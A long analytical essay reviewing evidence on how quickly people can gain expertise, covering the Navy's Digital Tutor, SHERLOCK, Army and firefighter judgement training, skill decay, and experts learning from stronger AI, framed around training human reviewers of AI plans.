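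Kulik and Fletcher's 2016 review covered 50 controlled evaluations of intelligent tutoring systems and found a median effect size of 0.66. In a later summary, Fletcher and Kulik reported that students who used these systems did better than conventional classes in 46 of the 50. Individual effects ranged from −0.34 to 3.18, with the Navy's Digital Tutor among the highest. Fletcher and Kulik suggest that software may teach better than people, but they rely on the 1982 review in which the tutors were largely schoolchildren, so VanLehn's comparison is more informative.

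The results depended heavily on who wrote the test. In the 2016 review, the average effect was about 0.73 on tests made locally by researchers or teachers and about 0.13 on standardised tests. Narrow tests had also produced larger effects in the school studies. SHERLOCK's tests were local, so its effects should be compared with the 0.73 average.

Kulik and Fletcher left six evaluations out of their averages because the comparison groups had received something other than conventional teaching. The effects in those six were small. This strengthens the doubt about SHERLOCK's comparison group, which might have closed much of the gap if it had practised the same faults in some other way.

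### The cost of building a tutor

Developers of intelligent tutoring systems have commonly estimated that one hour of instruction takes 200 to 300 hours to build. At that rate, a 20-hour course like SHERLOCK would take 4,000 to 6,000 hours, or two to three years of full-time work for one person. Analysing the expertise can add much more. The Air Force research programme that produced SHERLOCK lasted more than ten years and involved hundreds of technicians, three of whom went to work in the laboratory as experts.

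Better authoring tools have reduced development time. In 2009, Vincent Aleven and colleagues described an approach in which an author demonstrates correct and incorrect solutions to each problem instead of programming general rules. They estimated that this made development four to eight times as efficient, which would bring it down to 25 to 75 hours of work per hour of instruction. The author still has to prepare separate solutions for different problems, although templates save some of the work.

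A tutor can still pay for itself when the skill is valuable enough. Lesgold later worked on several tutors with the chip manufacturer Intel, and says the last one cost about $70,000 to develop. The first time a trainee used what it taught, Intel saved about $80,000.

Intel's technicians could reuse the same training whenever a similar fault occurred. An AI system's plans might each depend on different ideas, so a company would need new lessons much more often. At the traditional rate, a two-hour lesson on one plan would take one person 400 to 600 hours to build, or 10 to 15 weeks of full-time work, and the plan might be out of date by then. Language models can now tutor without anyone programming each response, which removes much of this work. But someone still has to find out which ideas the reviewer lacks and write problems that require those ideas.

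## The DARPA Digital Tutor for Navy technicians

The Digital Tutor's developers spent about half their money on human tutors before writing most of the software, to find out what Navy computer technicians needed to know and how the best teachers taught it. They hoped to teach recruits in 16 weeks the skills that technicians usually acquire over years at sea. In troubleshooting, graduates outscored experienced technicians by 4.19 standard deviations, more than twice Bloom's two sigmas, but much of that figure comes from how the evaluators calculated it.

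### Recording the tutors

DARPA chose information technology (IT) as the Tutor's subject after reviewing technical courses across the armed forces. The Navy trained about 2,000 new sailors as IT technicians each year, yet crews still sent about 5,000 problems a year to civilian experts on shore because nobody on board could solve them. Acuitus, a small Californian company, built the Tutor. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research centre that works for the Pentagon, ran most of the tests.

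According to Fletcher and Morrison, who evaluated the Tutor for IDA, the developers began by interviewing and observing technicians whom colleagues considered experts, to find the experiences and problems that had taught them most. They then looked for tutors who knew one area thoroughly, such as routers or operating systems, and could teach it one-on-one. Each candidate auditioned by tutoring a typical student for half an hour, and the developers hired 24.

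In 2009 the tutors taught a 16-week course to 15 sailors, nearly always one-to-one. Software was ready for only the first week. The sailors often studied the same topic with several tutors, who explained it in different ways. An author, usually one of the tutors, reviewed recordings of the sessions and worked with an engineer to turn them into lessons. The team built the software one part at a time, tried each part on learners and revised it until it taught well enough. Fletcher and Casebeer (2014), in *A Digital Tutor for Accelerating Technical Expertise*, put the cost of the project at $35.5 million.

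The human tutors had already achieved much of what the software did later. Twelve of the 15 sailors finished the course, and IDA compared them with 12 technicians with an average of 7.2 years' experience. The sailors averaged 144 points on a written test, against 86 for the technicians. They also scored higher in troubleshooting, 121 to 89, although that difference could have been due to chance. Three years later, graduates of the software version averaged 158 on the same written questions. That score was not significantly higher than 144, but it suggests that the software preserved most of what the tutors taught.

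### How the software taught

Learners worked on a small network running the same programs as Navy ships, and discussed each problem with the Tutor in writing. One problem from the final test began with a complaint that a Lt Sulu wasn't receiving email. The examiners had given the mail server a wrong instruction about where to send network traffic, and the technicians had to find and delete it. The examiners rated this problem very hard and expected it to take 30 minutes.

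The Tutor consisted of several programs. An inference engine tracked what learners did on the network and inferred which plan they were following and what they had understood or misunderstood. An instruction engine used these inferences to choose the next problem and to decide when a learner should stop and reflect. It also had to distinguish typing errors from misconceptions. A conversation module handled the written dialogue and set frequent tests, some requiring a short paragraph of explanation. If a learner needed help that the software couldn't give, another program called a human instructor.

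The developers based the Tutor's teaching rules on how the human tutors had taught. The Tutor rarely gave the answer or a direct hint, whereas SHERLOCK's hints had become more and more explicit. It never stated a learner's misconception. When learners got stuck, it went back over what they already knew and asked why something had or hadn't happened. For example, if restarting Lt Sulu's email program didn't help, the learner might have to explain what that ruled out. The Tutor questioned right answers as well as wrong ones. If learners misapplied an idea they had already mastered, it let them carry on until they noticed the mistake themselves.

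Each topic lasted about a week, and nobody could finish early. Fast learners got harder problems, related topics that others had no time for, or problems with little or no help. Exercises started at a few minutes and built up to open-ended problems of 30 to 40 minutes.

People still did a good deal of the teaching. Students typically spent six hours a day with the Tutor and two in a study hall, where a Navy instructor worked with about five of them. An IT expert often joined the last study hall of the week to help with difficult questions. Over 16 weeks, the study halls added up to 160 hours of small-group work, so the results can't be credited to the software alone.

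Other developers would find the Tutor hard to copy from the published reports. Andy Matuschak, who designs and studies learning tools, complains that the reports contain too little detail to build on. In *DARPA Digital Tutor*, he points out that they describe how the software modelled each learner and used the model to choose the next lesson, but don't explain how it made the choice.

### The final test

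In spring 2012, IDA compared 12 graduates of the complete Tutor with 12 from the Navy's 35-week classroom course and 12 experienced technicians from the fleet. The Tutor's graduates were recruits who had started with no IT experience, but they averaged about the 81st percentile on the armed forces' aptitude test.

| Test | Digital Tutor | 35-week course | Fleet technicians |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Troubleshooting, average team total | 132 | 50 | 70 |
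| Problems solved, out of those attempted | 104 of 140 | 33 of 87 | 52 of 101 |
| Attempts that left a harmful change | 14% | 33% | 41% |
| Written test, out of 349 | 238 | 133 | 105 |
| Interview, from 0 to 5 | 2.65 | 2.11 | 1.93 |
| Network design, average mark from 0 to 5 | 3.89 | 1.71 | 2.73 |
| Security, share of available points | 44% | 45% | 69% |

Troubleshooting was the main test. Teams of three spent two and a half days on faults taken from real requests for help, and Navy examiners marked each solution from 0 to 5. Teams trained by the Tutor solved 65 percent of the hard problems they attempted, compared with 33 percent for the fleet teams. They also solved three of the five very hard problems, which neither of the other groups attempted.

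The Tutor teams also did less damage, which matters because technicians' own repairs cause about a fifth of the problems that ships report. About 1.5 percent of the Tutor teams' attempts left behind a severely harmful change, compared with 7.1 percent for the fleet teams and 12.5 percent for the classroom graduates.

The Tutor's graduates outscored the fleet technicians by 133 points on the written test. Fletcher and Morrison's 2014 report gives higher scores for all three groups, but the same order and a similar lead of 139 points. The technicians may have been at a disadvantage, because some specialise in one area at sea and their knowledge of the others goes out of date.

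In the interviews, a mark of 5 meant that someone knew at least as much about a topic as the senior specialists asking the questions. One of the Tutor's graduates got three 5s, the only ones anybody received. The graduates outperformed experienced fleet technicians, but their average mark of 2.65 was still far below the interviewers' level. The interviewers could recognise the fleet technicians by their age and rank, which might have influenced the marks.

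The design exercise gave each group six hours to build a network that met a list of requirements. Fletcher and Morrison's two summary tables give different results. One shows the Tutor's graduates with an advantage of 0.74 standard deviations over the fleet and 1.52 over the classroom course, and the other shows 0.33 and 0.63. Only the 1.52 is statistically significant. The earlier *DARPA Digital Tutor* (Morrison and Fletcher, 2012) gives 0.60 and 1.14. The differences between the average marks are the same in both reports, so the discrepancy seems to come from how the standardized figures were calculated. With only two teams from each group, the exercise would be weak evidence even if the figures agreed.

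### Where the 4.19 comes from

The effect size of 4.19 compares the total scores of four Tutor teams with those of four fleet teams. The combined standard deviation of the totals was 12.9:

$$\frac{132.4 - 70.0}{12.9} \times 0.87 \approx 4.2$$

The 0.87 is a standard correction for small samples. With so few teams, the result is very uncertain, and a common approximation gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 1.7 to 6.7.

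The evaluators could instead have compared marks on individual problems. The Tutor's teams averaged 3.78 per problem, with a standard deviation of 1.91, and the fleet teams averaged 2.00, with a standard deviation of 2.26. The combined standard deviation is 2.09:

$$\frac{3.78 - 2.00}{2.09} \approx 0.85$$

Morrison and Fletcher published this figure in 2012, and Fletcher and Casebeer give 0.74 for the same comparison. The teams' performance is the same in both, but the effect sizes differ because marks vary much more from problem to problem than totals vary from team to team.

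Adding up scores over many problems explains most of the difference. Each of the Tutor's teams attempted about 35 problems. If luck on one problem is unrelated to luck on the next, the lead in total score is 35 times the lead on a single problem, but the spread is only about six times as large, because random variation grows with the square root of the number of problems. The effect size should then be about six times as large, which gives 5.0, or 4.4 after the small-sample correction. A longer test would have produced a bigger effect even if nobody had learned more.

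Bloom's two sigmas came from the total scores of individual pupils, so neither figure is directly comparable with it. A mark on a single problem depends heavily on luck, so 0.85 is probably too low for that comparison. The 4.19 is probably too high, because teams of three even out the differences between people.

In a November 2010 test, 20 sailors who had spent seven weeks with the Tutor and 20 graduates of a 19-week classroom course each worked alone on 15 problems. The Tutor's students averaged 26.6 points and the graduates 5.7, an effect size of 1.86. This is close to Bloom's figure, but the comparison was with other trainees, many of whom scored zero, which inflated the effect size.

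Part of the Tutor teams' lead over the fleet teams came from speed. Problems that a team never attempted scored zero, and the fleet teams attempted 101 problems while the Tutor teams attempted 140. Counting only attempted problems raises the fleet average from 2.00 to about 2.77 and reduces the lead from 1.78 marks per problem to about 1.0. Slightly more than half of the lead therefore came from better solutions, and the rest came from attempting more problems in the time available.

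### Security, the subject without a good tutor

The security expert's command recalled him soon after the human-tutored course began. The developers had to find substitutes quickly, who knew the subject less well and were weaker tutors. Lectures replaced much of the one-to-one teaching, and the problem carried over into the software.

In the final test, teams had half a day to find and fix security faults, such as viruses and compromised passwords. The Tutor's graduates did no better than those from the classroom course and scored 25 percentage points below the fleet technicians. Each group had four teams, so the gap with the fleet technicians could be due to chance. However, the human-tutored sailors had also done worse than experienced technicians in security in 2009. The Tutor's graduates scored slightly below both other groups on the written test's security questions.

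This failure is some of the better evidence that the tutoring worked in other subjects. If the graduates had done well in those subjects only because they were more able or motivated, they should have had some advantage in security too. The blogger SebastianG makes a similar argument in *DARPA Digital Tutor* (2020). But the security training lacked expert content, skilled tutoring and interactive practice, so the result can't show which of these mattered most. Good tutors may not have been enough on their own, since the graduates also had no advantage on questions about the Unix operating system, where the evaluators mention no shortage of tutors.

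The graduates' skill in other areas also didn't transfer to security. So a reviewer who had learned how a network operates could understand most of an AI system's plan for the network and still miss a security flaw.

### How fair the comparison was

Fletcher and Casebeer say the 12 Tutor graduates in the main comparison were drawn at random from two classes of 20. However, Morrison and Fletcher report that these 12 scored 62 points higher on the written test than the 26 other classmates who took it. Fewer than one in 10,000 random draws would produce a gap that large. Either the draw was not random, or those chosen prepared harder because they knew about the comparison in advance.

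Including the classmates lowers the graduates' average from 238 points to about 196. Their lead over the fleet technicians shrinks by about a third, from 133 points to about 91, but is still large. The classmates didn't take the troubleshooting test, so the same correction isn't possible for those scores.

It is also unclear how good the fleet technicians were. The 2012 report calls them representative of people with their experience, while the 2014 report says their commands had picked them as especially capable. Their experience ranged from 4 to 15 years, although Acuitus' *Our Programs* says they all had ten.

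The choice of problems may have put the experienced technicians at a disadvantage. The examiners took the faults from about 20,000 requests that ships had sent to shore, usually because the technicians on board couldn't solve them. The test therefore left out the everyday faults that experienced technicians fix without help. It shows who was better at faults that ordinary crews can't fix, which may matter most to a reviewer, but it probably exaggerates the difference in day-to-day work.

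Critics also suspect that the Tutor taught to the test. The developer supplied some of the written test questions, although IDA and a Navy command checked them for relevance. The criticism applies less to the troubleshooting problems, because they came from real ships and the teams had to repair actual systems.

Fletcher and Morrison acknowledge that the groups were small and that readers may question whether the comparison groups were strong enough. They judged the technicians' expertise from certificates, fitness reports and the opinions of commanders and colleagues. In reply to the objection that the courses taught different things, they argue that training should be judged by how well people do the job, so developers may choose whatever content improves performance. That is reasonable if the Navy is deciding which course to buy, but it means the test can't separate the benefit of the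 teaching method from that of choosing better material.

Small samples alone are unlikely to explain the results, because other sailors also did well with earlier versions of the Tutor. After four weeks with it, 20 students averaged 126 points on a written test, compared with 96 for ten Navy instructors. After seven weeks, another 20 averaged 208, compared with 149 for the instructors. But IDA ran all of these tests, and nobody appears to have independently repeated the comparison with experienced technicians.

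SebastianG suggests that maintaining a network may be easier to teach than, say, commanding a ship, because the underlying ideas may be closer to the basic facts and a technician can quickly see whether a repair has worked. SebastianG still thinks it would be unfair to stop calling these skills expertise just because a short course can teach them. For a reviewer, how soon feedback arrives may matter more than whether the skill counts as expertise, since the consequences of approving a bad plan may take months to appear.

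### Veterans looking for work

The US Department of Veterans Affairs paid for an 18-week civilian version of the course. Of the 2,408 veterans who registered interest, 837 completed the application, about 200 met the requirements and 100 started. Ninety-seven finished, and none of the other three left for academic reasons. Most of the 100 had been unemployed, though 44 had bachelor's degrees.

Nearly all who looked for work found it, but the reports give different figures for their pay. Fletcher and Casebeer say job offers averaged $65,000 a year. Fletcher and Morrison give a median salary of $73,000 six months after the course, which they say is typical of a network administrator with three to five years' experience.

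A later survey of a larger group found lower starting pay. *Digital Tutor Veterans Pilot Program* (Lepper and Newkirk, 2017) followed 129 veterans, of whom 126 graduated and 108 took IT jobs. Starting salaries averaged $54,500, excluding benefits such as bonuses, and had risen to about $73,400 by the latest survey, up to 2.75 years after the veterans started work. More than 60 percent of the graduates had been promoted at least once. Newkirk co-founded Acuitus, so the evaluation was not independent.

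The veterans' success suggests that the training was useful outside the Navy and that its benefits lasted. They worked for more than 50 companies, often on systems they had not studied. But there was no control group, and people who complete a demanding application may be more likely to find work anyway. The course also helped the veterans rewrite their military CVs and prepare for interviews. The hundred or so eligible veterans who did not get a place could have provided a comparison, if the organisers had allocated places at random and followed both groups.

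Pay is also an indirect measure of skill. Morrison and Fletcher had recommended testing the sailors again after 12 to 18 months, which would have shown how much they retained, but IDA's later reports contain no such test.

### What became of the Tutor

The Navy signed a contract in December 2014 to use the Tutor at its training centre in Pensacola, Florida. According to Navy News Service, the first class of 18 graduated in September 2015, and the Navy planned to train 800 students over three years. The full course began with computer-based lessons and classes on basic computing and naval communications, and ended with training on the Navy's shipboard systems. It took 27 weeks, compared with 37 for the usual route. That is a reduction of about a quarter, much less than a comparison between 16 weeks and nine years implies.

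By January 2017, hundreds of recruits were using the Tutor each year, according to Lepper and Newkirk. That October, IDA and the National Academies held a workshop on digital tutors, and Fletcher reports a consensus that the technology was ready for wider use. Two years later, the U.S. Navy reorganised its IT training to get sailors to their ships sooner, with the skills they would need for their first 18 to 24 months there. The Tutor had nearly the opposite aim, which was to teach sailors years' worth of skill before their first posting. It is unclear whether the Navy still uses the Tutor.

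The wider use that the workshop expected has been slow to arrive. DARPA (2022) again called for ideas for AI tools to help adults learn complex subjects, including cyber defence. Acuitus went on to offer IT training, mainly to veterans. Eric Bailey, who says he was largely responsible for the Tutor, has founded a company focused on mathematics for young children. Another company, Synthesis, says its mathematics tutor for children builds on the DARPA work, but Matuschak sees little connection between the two.

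The cost of copying the method probably discouraged imitators. Each new subject would need its own experts, auditions, recorded course and programmers. Fletcher and Morrison add that a tutor must be paid for up front, while the savings arrive slowly and often go to a different organisation.

### About 1.3 hours per idea

Lepper and Newkirk say that the Navy curriculum covered "five hundred core ideas". Sixteen weeks of 40 hours is 640 hours, so the average is:

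$$\frac{16 \times 40}{500} \approx 1.3 \text{ hours per idea}$$

This assumes that students learned all 500 ideas during the eight-hour training day and did no further study in the evenings. It also counts the study halls, and treats all of the time as time spent on the core ideas. Other assumptions give somewhat different results:

| Assumption | Hours | Ideas learned | Hours per idea |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
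| Only the six hours a day with the software count | 480 | 500 | 1.0 |
| All training time counts | 640 | 500 | 1.3 |
| Students learned 68% of the ideas | 640 | 341 | 1.9 |
| Students learned 56% of the ideas | 640 | 280 | 2.3 |

The last two rows use the written test as a guide to how many ideas the students had learned, but only a rough one, because some of the points were for facts. The 12 graduates in the main comparison earned 68 percent of the points, and all 38 who took the test averaged about 56 percent. Lepper and Newkirk also mention "a thousand hours of content" in the veterans' version, which would be two hours per idea if each student worked through all of it.

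The developers have not explained what counts as a core idea, and dividing up the subject differently could easily double or halve the figure. The average also includes practice on later problems that reused the same idea. A student might spend 20 minutes learning an idea one day and the remaining hour using it over the following weeks. Teaching it in a single 80-minute session might not work as well.

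The students also learned the ideas in a planned order, so that each one could build on those before it. Someone who needed only the 400th idea might have to learn dozens of earlier ones first. Preparing the lessons cost about $71,000 per idea, if the whole $35.5 million is divided by 500.

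## Military training in tactical judgement

Armed forces have tried to teach tactical judgement in hours by having trainees work through short scenarios and compare their thinking with that of experienced commanders. The commanders' views take the place of an answer key, because even a victory doesn't show that a plan was the best one. An officer can't rerun the battle with a different plan, whereas a Navy technician can test a repair and see at once whether it has worked.

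### Think Like a Commander

The US Army Research Institute developed a programme called Think Like a Commander to help officers respond when events upset their plans. Its researchers took the idea from chess training. After the Soviet Union broke up, its trainers published manuals of exercises that drilled players in grandmasters' ways of thinking until these became automatic, and the researchers hoped to do the same for battlefield thinking. They identified eight habits of tactical experts, such as treating the enemy as people with plans of their own, judging how long each action will take, and preparing for things to go wrong.

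Shadrick and Lussier (2004), in *Assessment of the Think Like a Commander Training Program*, tested it on 24 students in a course for armour captains at Fort Knox, Kentucky. Each exercise began with a video, a few minutes long, that ended in a tactical problem. The captains didn't have to solve the problem. They listed what a commander should consider before making a decision, and then discussed the situation with an instructor. Finally, they compared their lists with about 16 considerations chosen by a panel of expert commanders, gave themselves a point for each match, and saw which of the eight habits they had neglected. The instructors allowed less and less time for writing:

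| Exercise | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Minutes allowed | 15 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Average score out of 16 | 6.2 | 7.8 | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.5 | 9.0 | 10.3 |

The average share of the experts' considerations that the captains identified rose from 39 to 65 percent, or by about two standard deviations. The captains spent 58 minutes writing, plus time on the videos and discussions.

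Captains might have marked themselves more generously as the course went on, so a tactical expert checked their lists. The expert confirmed 82 to 93 percent of the points, with the share slightly lower when time was short and the notes became cryptic. Even if only 82 percent of the final points were genuine, compared with 93 percent of the first, the average would still have risen from 5.8 to 8.5.

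The trial had no untrained comparison group. Everyone did the exercises in the same order, so the later ones may have been easier, though Shadrick and Lussier say experts rated them all about equally difficult. All the exercises came from one larger scenario. Nobody tested whether the captains did better in realistic field exercises, and Shadrick and Lussier doubt that seven short exercises were enough to make any habit automatic.

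### Comparison with more senior officers

Three years later, *Accelerating the Development of Adaptive Performance* (Shadrick, Lussier and Fultz, 2007) reported a test of 143 officers untrained in the method. The officers did three exercises from the programme, with ten minutes for each. Two raters scored their lists without knowing anything about the officers' careers.

| Rank | Average years of service | Share of experts' considerations listed |
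|---|---:|---:|
| Lieutenants | 4.3 | 31% |
| Captains | 8.9 | 39% |
| Majors | 15.8 | 38% |
| Lieutenant colonels | 20.9 | 39% |

The captains in the first trial had finished at 65 percent, far above the lieutenant colonels. Shadrick and colleagues conclude that deliberate training may be much more efficient than experience, but they don't suggest that the captains could do a lieutenant colonel's job. They also note that the groups did different exercises, and that the trained captains had studied the eight habits and could look them up.

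The comparison looks weaker still because the captains averaged 39 percent before receiving feedback on any exercise, which already matched officers with 21 years' service. Beyond the rank of captain, extra years made no significant difference to scores on this test. A result described as "better than 21 years' experience" could therefore equally be described as "better than nine years' experience", much as with the Navy technicians.

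The untrained officers also give a rough idea of how much the captains would have improved without training. Their average rose from 31 percent on the first exercise to 39 percent on the second, even without feedback. Shadrick and colleagues suggest that they simply understood the task better by then. The captains in the earlier trial gained a similar amount between their first two exercises. If better understanding of the task explains that gain too, about 16 percentage points of the captains' improvement remain, or 1.2 standard deviations.

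Recent combat experience mattered more than rank. Officers who had served in Iraq or Afghanistan listed 40 percent of the experts' considerations, compared with 33 percent for those who had not, a difference of about two thirds of a standard deviation. This is some evidence that the experts' lists contain things officers learn in real operations. But lieutenants who had served there did no better than other lieutenants, and the officers who went may have differed from the rest in other ways.

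### ShadowBox

Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in the New York City Fire Department, wanted to prepare firefighters for unusual events such as earthquakes and terrorist attacks. In his method, a scenario stops at several points and trainees rank a few options, which may be actions, goals, things to watch or information to seek. They write down their reasons, then see how a panel of experts ranked the options and why. Most of the learning should come from working out what the experts noticed that the trainee missed. The experts don't have to be present, so one panel can train any number of people.

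Hintze tested the method in 2008 on 29 fire officers who had been lieutenants for less than a year. They worked through four scenarios in a day, and 14 of them saw the experts' answers. On the last scenario, those 14 scored 86.9 for agreement with the experts, compared with 73.6 for the others. The reported statistics imply an effect of about 1.4 standard deviations, but Hintze did not allow for differences in the officers' starting scores. He also led the discussions, so some of the benefit may have come from his teaching.

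Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how experts make decisions, adapted the method to work without a skilled teacher and called his version ShadowBox. *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training* (Klein and Borders, 2016) describes two trials for DARPA, which wanted soldiers and marines to gain civilians' cooperation without threatening them. In one scenario, marines have accidentally fired into a peaceful crowd and injured three children, and the trainee has to calm the situation.

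In the first trial, about 60 marines completed four scenarios on paper in roughly three hours. Klein and Borders counted how often a marine's first choice matched the expert panel's. Among the 29 who saw the experts' answers, agreement rose from 46 percent on the first scenario to 59 percent on the last. The marines who saw no answers finished at 44 percent, which gives an effect size of 0.63. The 13-point rise, which Klein and Borders call a 28 percent improvement, amounts to about one extra match in every two scenarios, because each scenario had only three or four decisions.

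The second trial, with 30 newly commissioned Army officers, used tablets and took an average of 47 minutes. Agreement rose from 48 to 58 percent. The trial had no comparison group, and everyone did the scenarios in the same order. The gain was nearly as large as in the first trial, which suggests that much of that trial's three hours was spent writing by hand.

Individual results varied widely. Eight of the 29 marines who saw the experts' answers agreed with them less at the end than at the start, as did ten of the 30 officers. Each scenario had few decisions, so many of these changes could be due to chance.

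### What agreement with experts proves

The trials show that some trainees can learn a panel's priorities within hours and apply them to a new scenario, but not that the priorities are right. Klein and Borders began with eight experts and excluded five because their answers didn't reflect the aim of winning civilians' trust. All five had extensive overseas combat experience but little experience cooperating with civilians. If those five had formed the panel, the same marines might have appeared to get worse.

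Excluding them made sense if the aim was to teach soldiers a policy DARPA had already chosen, but less sense if it was to find out which approach works. Klein and Borders acknowledge that they don't know how agreement with the panel translates into performance on the job. Both work for ShadowBox LLC, the company behind the method, so an independent trial would be particularly valuable.

The scoring also fits poorly with the purpose of the training. Klein explains in *Situational Judgement Tests vs. ShadowBox* that the method isn't meant to teach a single right answer. Trainees see minority views when the experts disagree, and trainers don't encourage them to accept the experts' choices uncritically. Yet the trials counted only agreement with the majority, so a marine who read a minority view and sensibly adopted it would have lost a point. Klein and Borders also didn't score the marines'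 written reasons, so a marine could have earned a point by picking the experts' option for a bad reason. Think Like a Commander has a related weakness, because an officer gets no credit for an important point the experts missed.

The choice of panel would be critical for a reviewer of AI plans. If the AI system that wrote the plans also supplied the model answers, a rising score would only show that the reviewer was learning to agree with the system. A panel of independent human experts would avoid this problem, if the company could find one.

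### A skill with a measurable outcome

Sonar operators listen for other vessels, and the distance at which they detect them in a trial at sea is a clear measure of success. The US Navy developed the Interactive Multi-Sensor Analysis Trainer (IMAT) to teach this work. According to Fletcher and Morrison, who cite a 2001 report by Chatham and Braddock, two days of training with a laptop version increased the area a submarine could search effectively by a factor of 10.5.

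If the search area is a circle around the submarine, its area grows with the square of the detection range:

$$\sqrt{10.5} \approx 3.2$$

The operators would then have detected targets about three times as far away. This is less striking than a factor of 10.5 but still a very large gain. Unlike an effect size, it doesn't depend on how widely the operators' scores were spread, nor does it depend on whether experts agree with the operators. The comparison was with crews who had no IMAT training, so we can't tell from it how much two days of another sonar course would have achieved.

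Reviewers could take a similar test in fields where plans have quick, measurable results. For example, they could judge old plans before learning how those plans turned out. Military planners have fewer such cases, because the plans they reject never produce an outcome.

### Compressing experience into hard cases

Hoffman and Feltovich recommend collecting hard cases, which are rare in ordinary work, and giving them to learners close together. They call this "tough case time compression". In *Accelerated Expertise*, a later book that grew out of the same research, Hoffman and Ward combine two theories of how people learn from such cases.

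*Accelerated Expertise*, a summary of the book of the same name on the business website Commoncog, explains how to build such a course. The designers identify real experts, interview them to draw out their reasoning, as SHERLOCK's developers did, and collect difficult cases along the way. They grade the cases by difficulty and turn them into exercises, from virtual-reality simulations to problems on paper. When an enemy changes tactics, the designers can add new cases without reorganising the whole course. This flexibility could also suit the training of reviewers.

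Cognitive flexibility theory explains why the cases should vary. In messy fields, several concepts apply to each case, and the same concept works differently from one case to the next. A trainee who learns about high ground only from battles in which holding it helped may conclude that it is always worth taking, and miss a case in which the hill is easy to surround. Hoffman and Feltovich warn that learners who start with a simplified version of a complex topic can keep serious misunderstandings long afterwards. On this theory, learners should meet exceptions early, even if it slows them down at first.

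Cognitive transformation theory, which Klein developed with Holly Baxter, is more concerned with people who already have a working model of their field. A model that usually works is hard to give up because people can explain away its occasional failures. Commoncog describes such models as "knowledge shields". Klein and Baxter therefore expect expertise to grow in steps, with little change for long periods until a serious failure makes someone rethink their model. ShadowBox is meant to bring on this failure safely by including wrong options that will appeal to trainees with a particular flawed model. Klein and Borders say that many marines reduced their strong emphasis on security and added the idea of building trust, as the theory predicts.

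If learning happens in steps, an average number of hours per concept poorly predicts how long one person will need. A reviewer might work through nine cases without visible progress and then understand the idea on the tenth. The theory also implies that experienced reviewers could need longer than beginners when an AI's plan contradicts what they know, much as physics students struggle to replace their idea of force.

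The evidence for the theory is limited. One study found that the theory's recommendations matched how experienced air traffic control instructors already taught, but this doesn't show that their students learned faster. The ShadowBox trials compared only the first scenario with the last, so they can't show whether the change was sudden or gradual. Klein also helped develop the theory and the training, and helped evaluate the results.

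The advice to start with whole, realistic cases conflicts with the design of many tutoring systems, which break a subject into small skills and teach them in order. Commoncog reports several objections to teaching this way, including that it takes too long and hides the connections between ideas. However, the Digital Tutor combined a planned order with realistic problems, so the two approaches may be compatible. How much basic teaching should come first probably depends on the subject and what learners already know.

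Hoffman and Feltovich list general findings on training, transfer, retention and teamwork, but warn that for each one, other studies have found the opposite result or no effect. They also doubt that anyone can write a general recipe for training people to a high level. According to Commoncog's account of the book, it may be possible to speed up only part of the path to expertise, such as the stage between senior apprentice and junior journeyman, and full mastery may still take ten years.

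### Using a skill in unfamiliar situations

The oldest theory of transfer, which Edward Thorndike proposed in the early 1900s, is that a skill carries over to a new task only as far as the two tasks share elements. It is hard to know which elements count. Hoffman and Feltovich describe chefs who could easily convert a recipe for 12 people into one for six, but did much worse when they had to apply the same arithmetic to the prices of meals. In another study, small changes to the rules of a card game significantly disrupted highly practised players.

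Varied practice can improve later performance. Children who practised throwing beanbags at targets from several distances were later more accurate at a distance in between than children who had practised only at that distance. The benefit may not be visible during training, because variety usually makes practice harder.

A 2009 study by Brennan and colleagues gives a more extreme example. University students learned to spot weapons in images of luggage, some with guided training and some on their own. The self-trained students did worst during practice, but on the later test they found the most weapons and raised the fewest false alarms. They also had a better sense of when they were right. The stakes were low, with a maximum prize of $7, and probably none of the students was a luggage inspector. Still, the result shows that a trainer who judges a method by how well learners do during practice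 could choose the wrong one.

Training exercises must require the same thinking as the real job, but they don't have to look like it. Several studies found that simple simulations on a personal computer could teach complex individual and team skills, and that making a simulator physically realistic did little to improve performance at work. Paper scenarios might therefore be enough to train a reviewer, if they require the same judgements as reviewing real plans.

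### How quickly skills fade

People lose skills fastest soon after they stop practising, and more slowly later. Hoffman and Feltovich collected results for different kinds of learning:

| What people had learned | Time without practice | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---:|
| New facts or words, without review | 1 day | Nearly 50% |
| Oceanographic analysis | 1 month | 21% |
| Problem solving | 2 months | 16% |
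| Tank gunners' and missile aimers' knowledge of their jobs | Up to 18 months | 5% |
| Flying an F-16 fighter | More than a few months | At least 20% |
| Flying an F-16 fighter | A long break | 60–70% |

The F-16 figures are estimates based on trainers' experience. The others come from tests that measured different things, so the table doesn't show that problem solving fades more slowly than oceanographic analysis. The gunners and aimers lost more of their practical skill than of their knowledge. Similarly, a reviewer might remember a concept well enough to pass a written quiz but no longer be able to apply it.

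A 1998 review by Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined many studies of skill loss. Hoffman and Feltovich summarise its main result as the average person performing at "less than 92%" of their earlier level after a year without practice. If this is a share of the earlier score, the loss could be as small as 8 percent. If it is a percentile, meaning that the average person scores below 92 percent of people's scores before the break, the loss is about 1.4 standard deviations, which would cancel a gain as large as the one in Hintze's trial. Most research on skill loss concerns simple tasks, such as memorising words or tracking a moving target, so it may not apply well to complex judgement.

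Occasional use doesn't fully protect a skill. In one study, civilian pilots who had flown during the two years after their training kept more of their ability than those who had not, but they still got significantly worse. Skills that combined thinking with control of the aircraft were among those that declined most.

Extra practice after the first success slows the loss. If a learner needs ten attempts to reach the required standard and then makes ten more, psychologists call this 100 percent overlearning. Spreading practice out also helps. Harry Bahrick and Elizabeth Phelps found that people who had learned Spanish vocabulary in sessions spread over 30 days remembered more of it eight years later than those who had studied in back-to-back sessions. The best gap between sessions seems to be about as long as the learner needs to remember the material. A reviewer who would next need a concept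 in a month should therefore practise it again after about a month, so even a concept that takes only two hours to learn may need practice spread over several weeks.

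## Experts learning from stronger AI in chess, Go and mathematics

Everyone described so far was learning something that other people already knew. When an AI system outperforms every human, no human expert can supply the right answers or explain the ideas behind them. Evidence on whether people can still learn from the AI comes from chess grandmasters, professional Go players and, since autumn 2026, specialists working through AI-written proofs.

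### Finding a concept that has no name

AlphaZero picks its moves with a neural network, which rates the possible moves in a position, and a search, which follows the promising ones several turns ahead. Each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers for the position, 16,384 of them in the layer that Schut and colleagues mainly studied. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a set of weights, one for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

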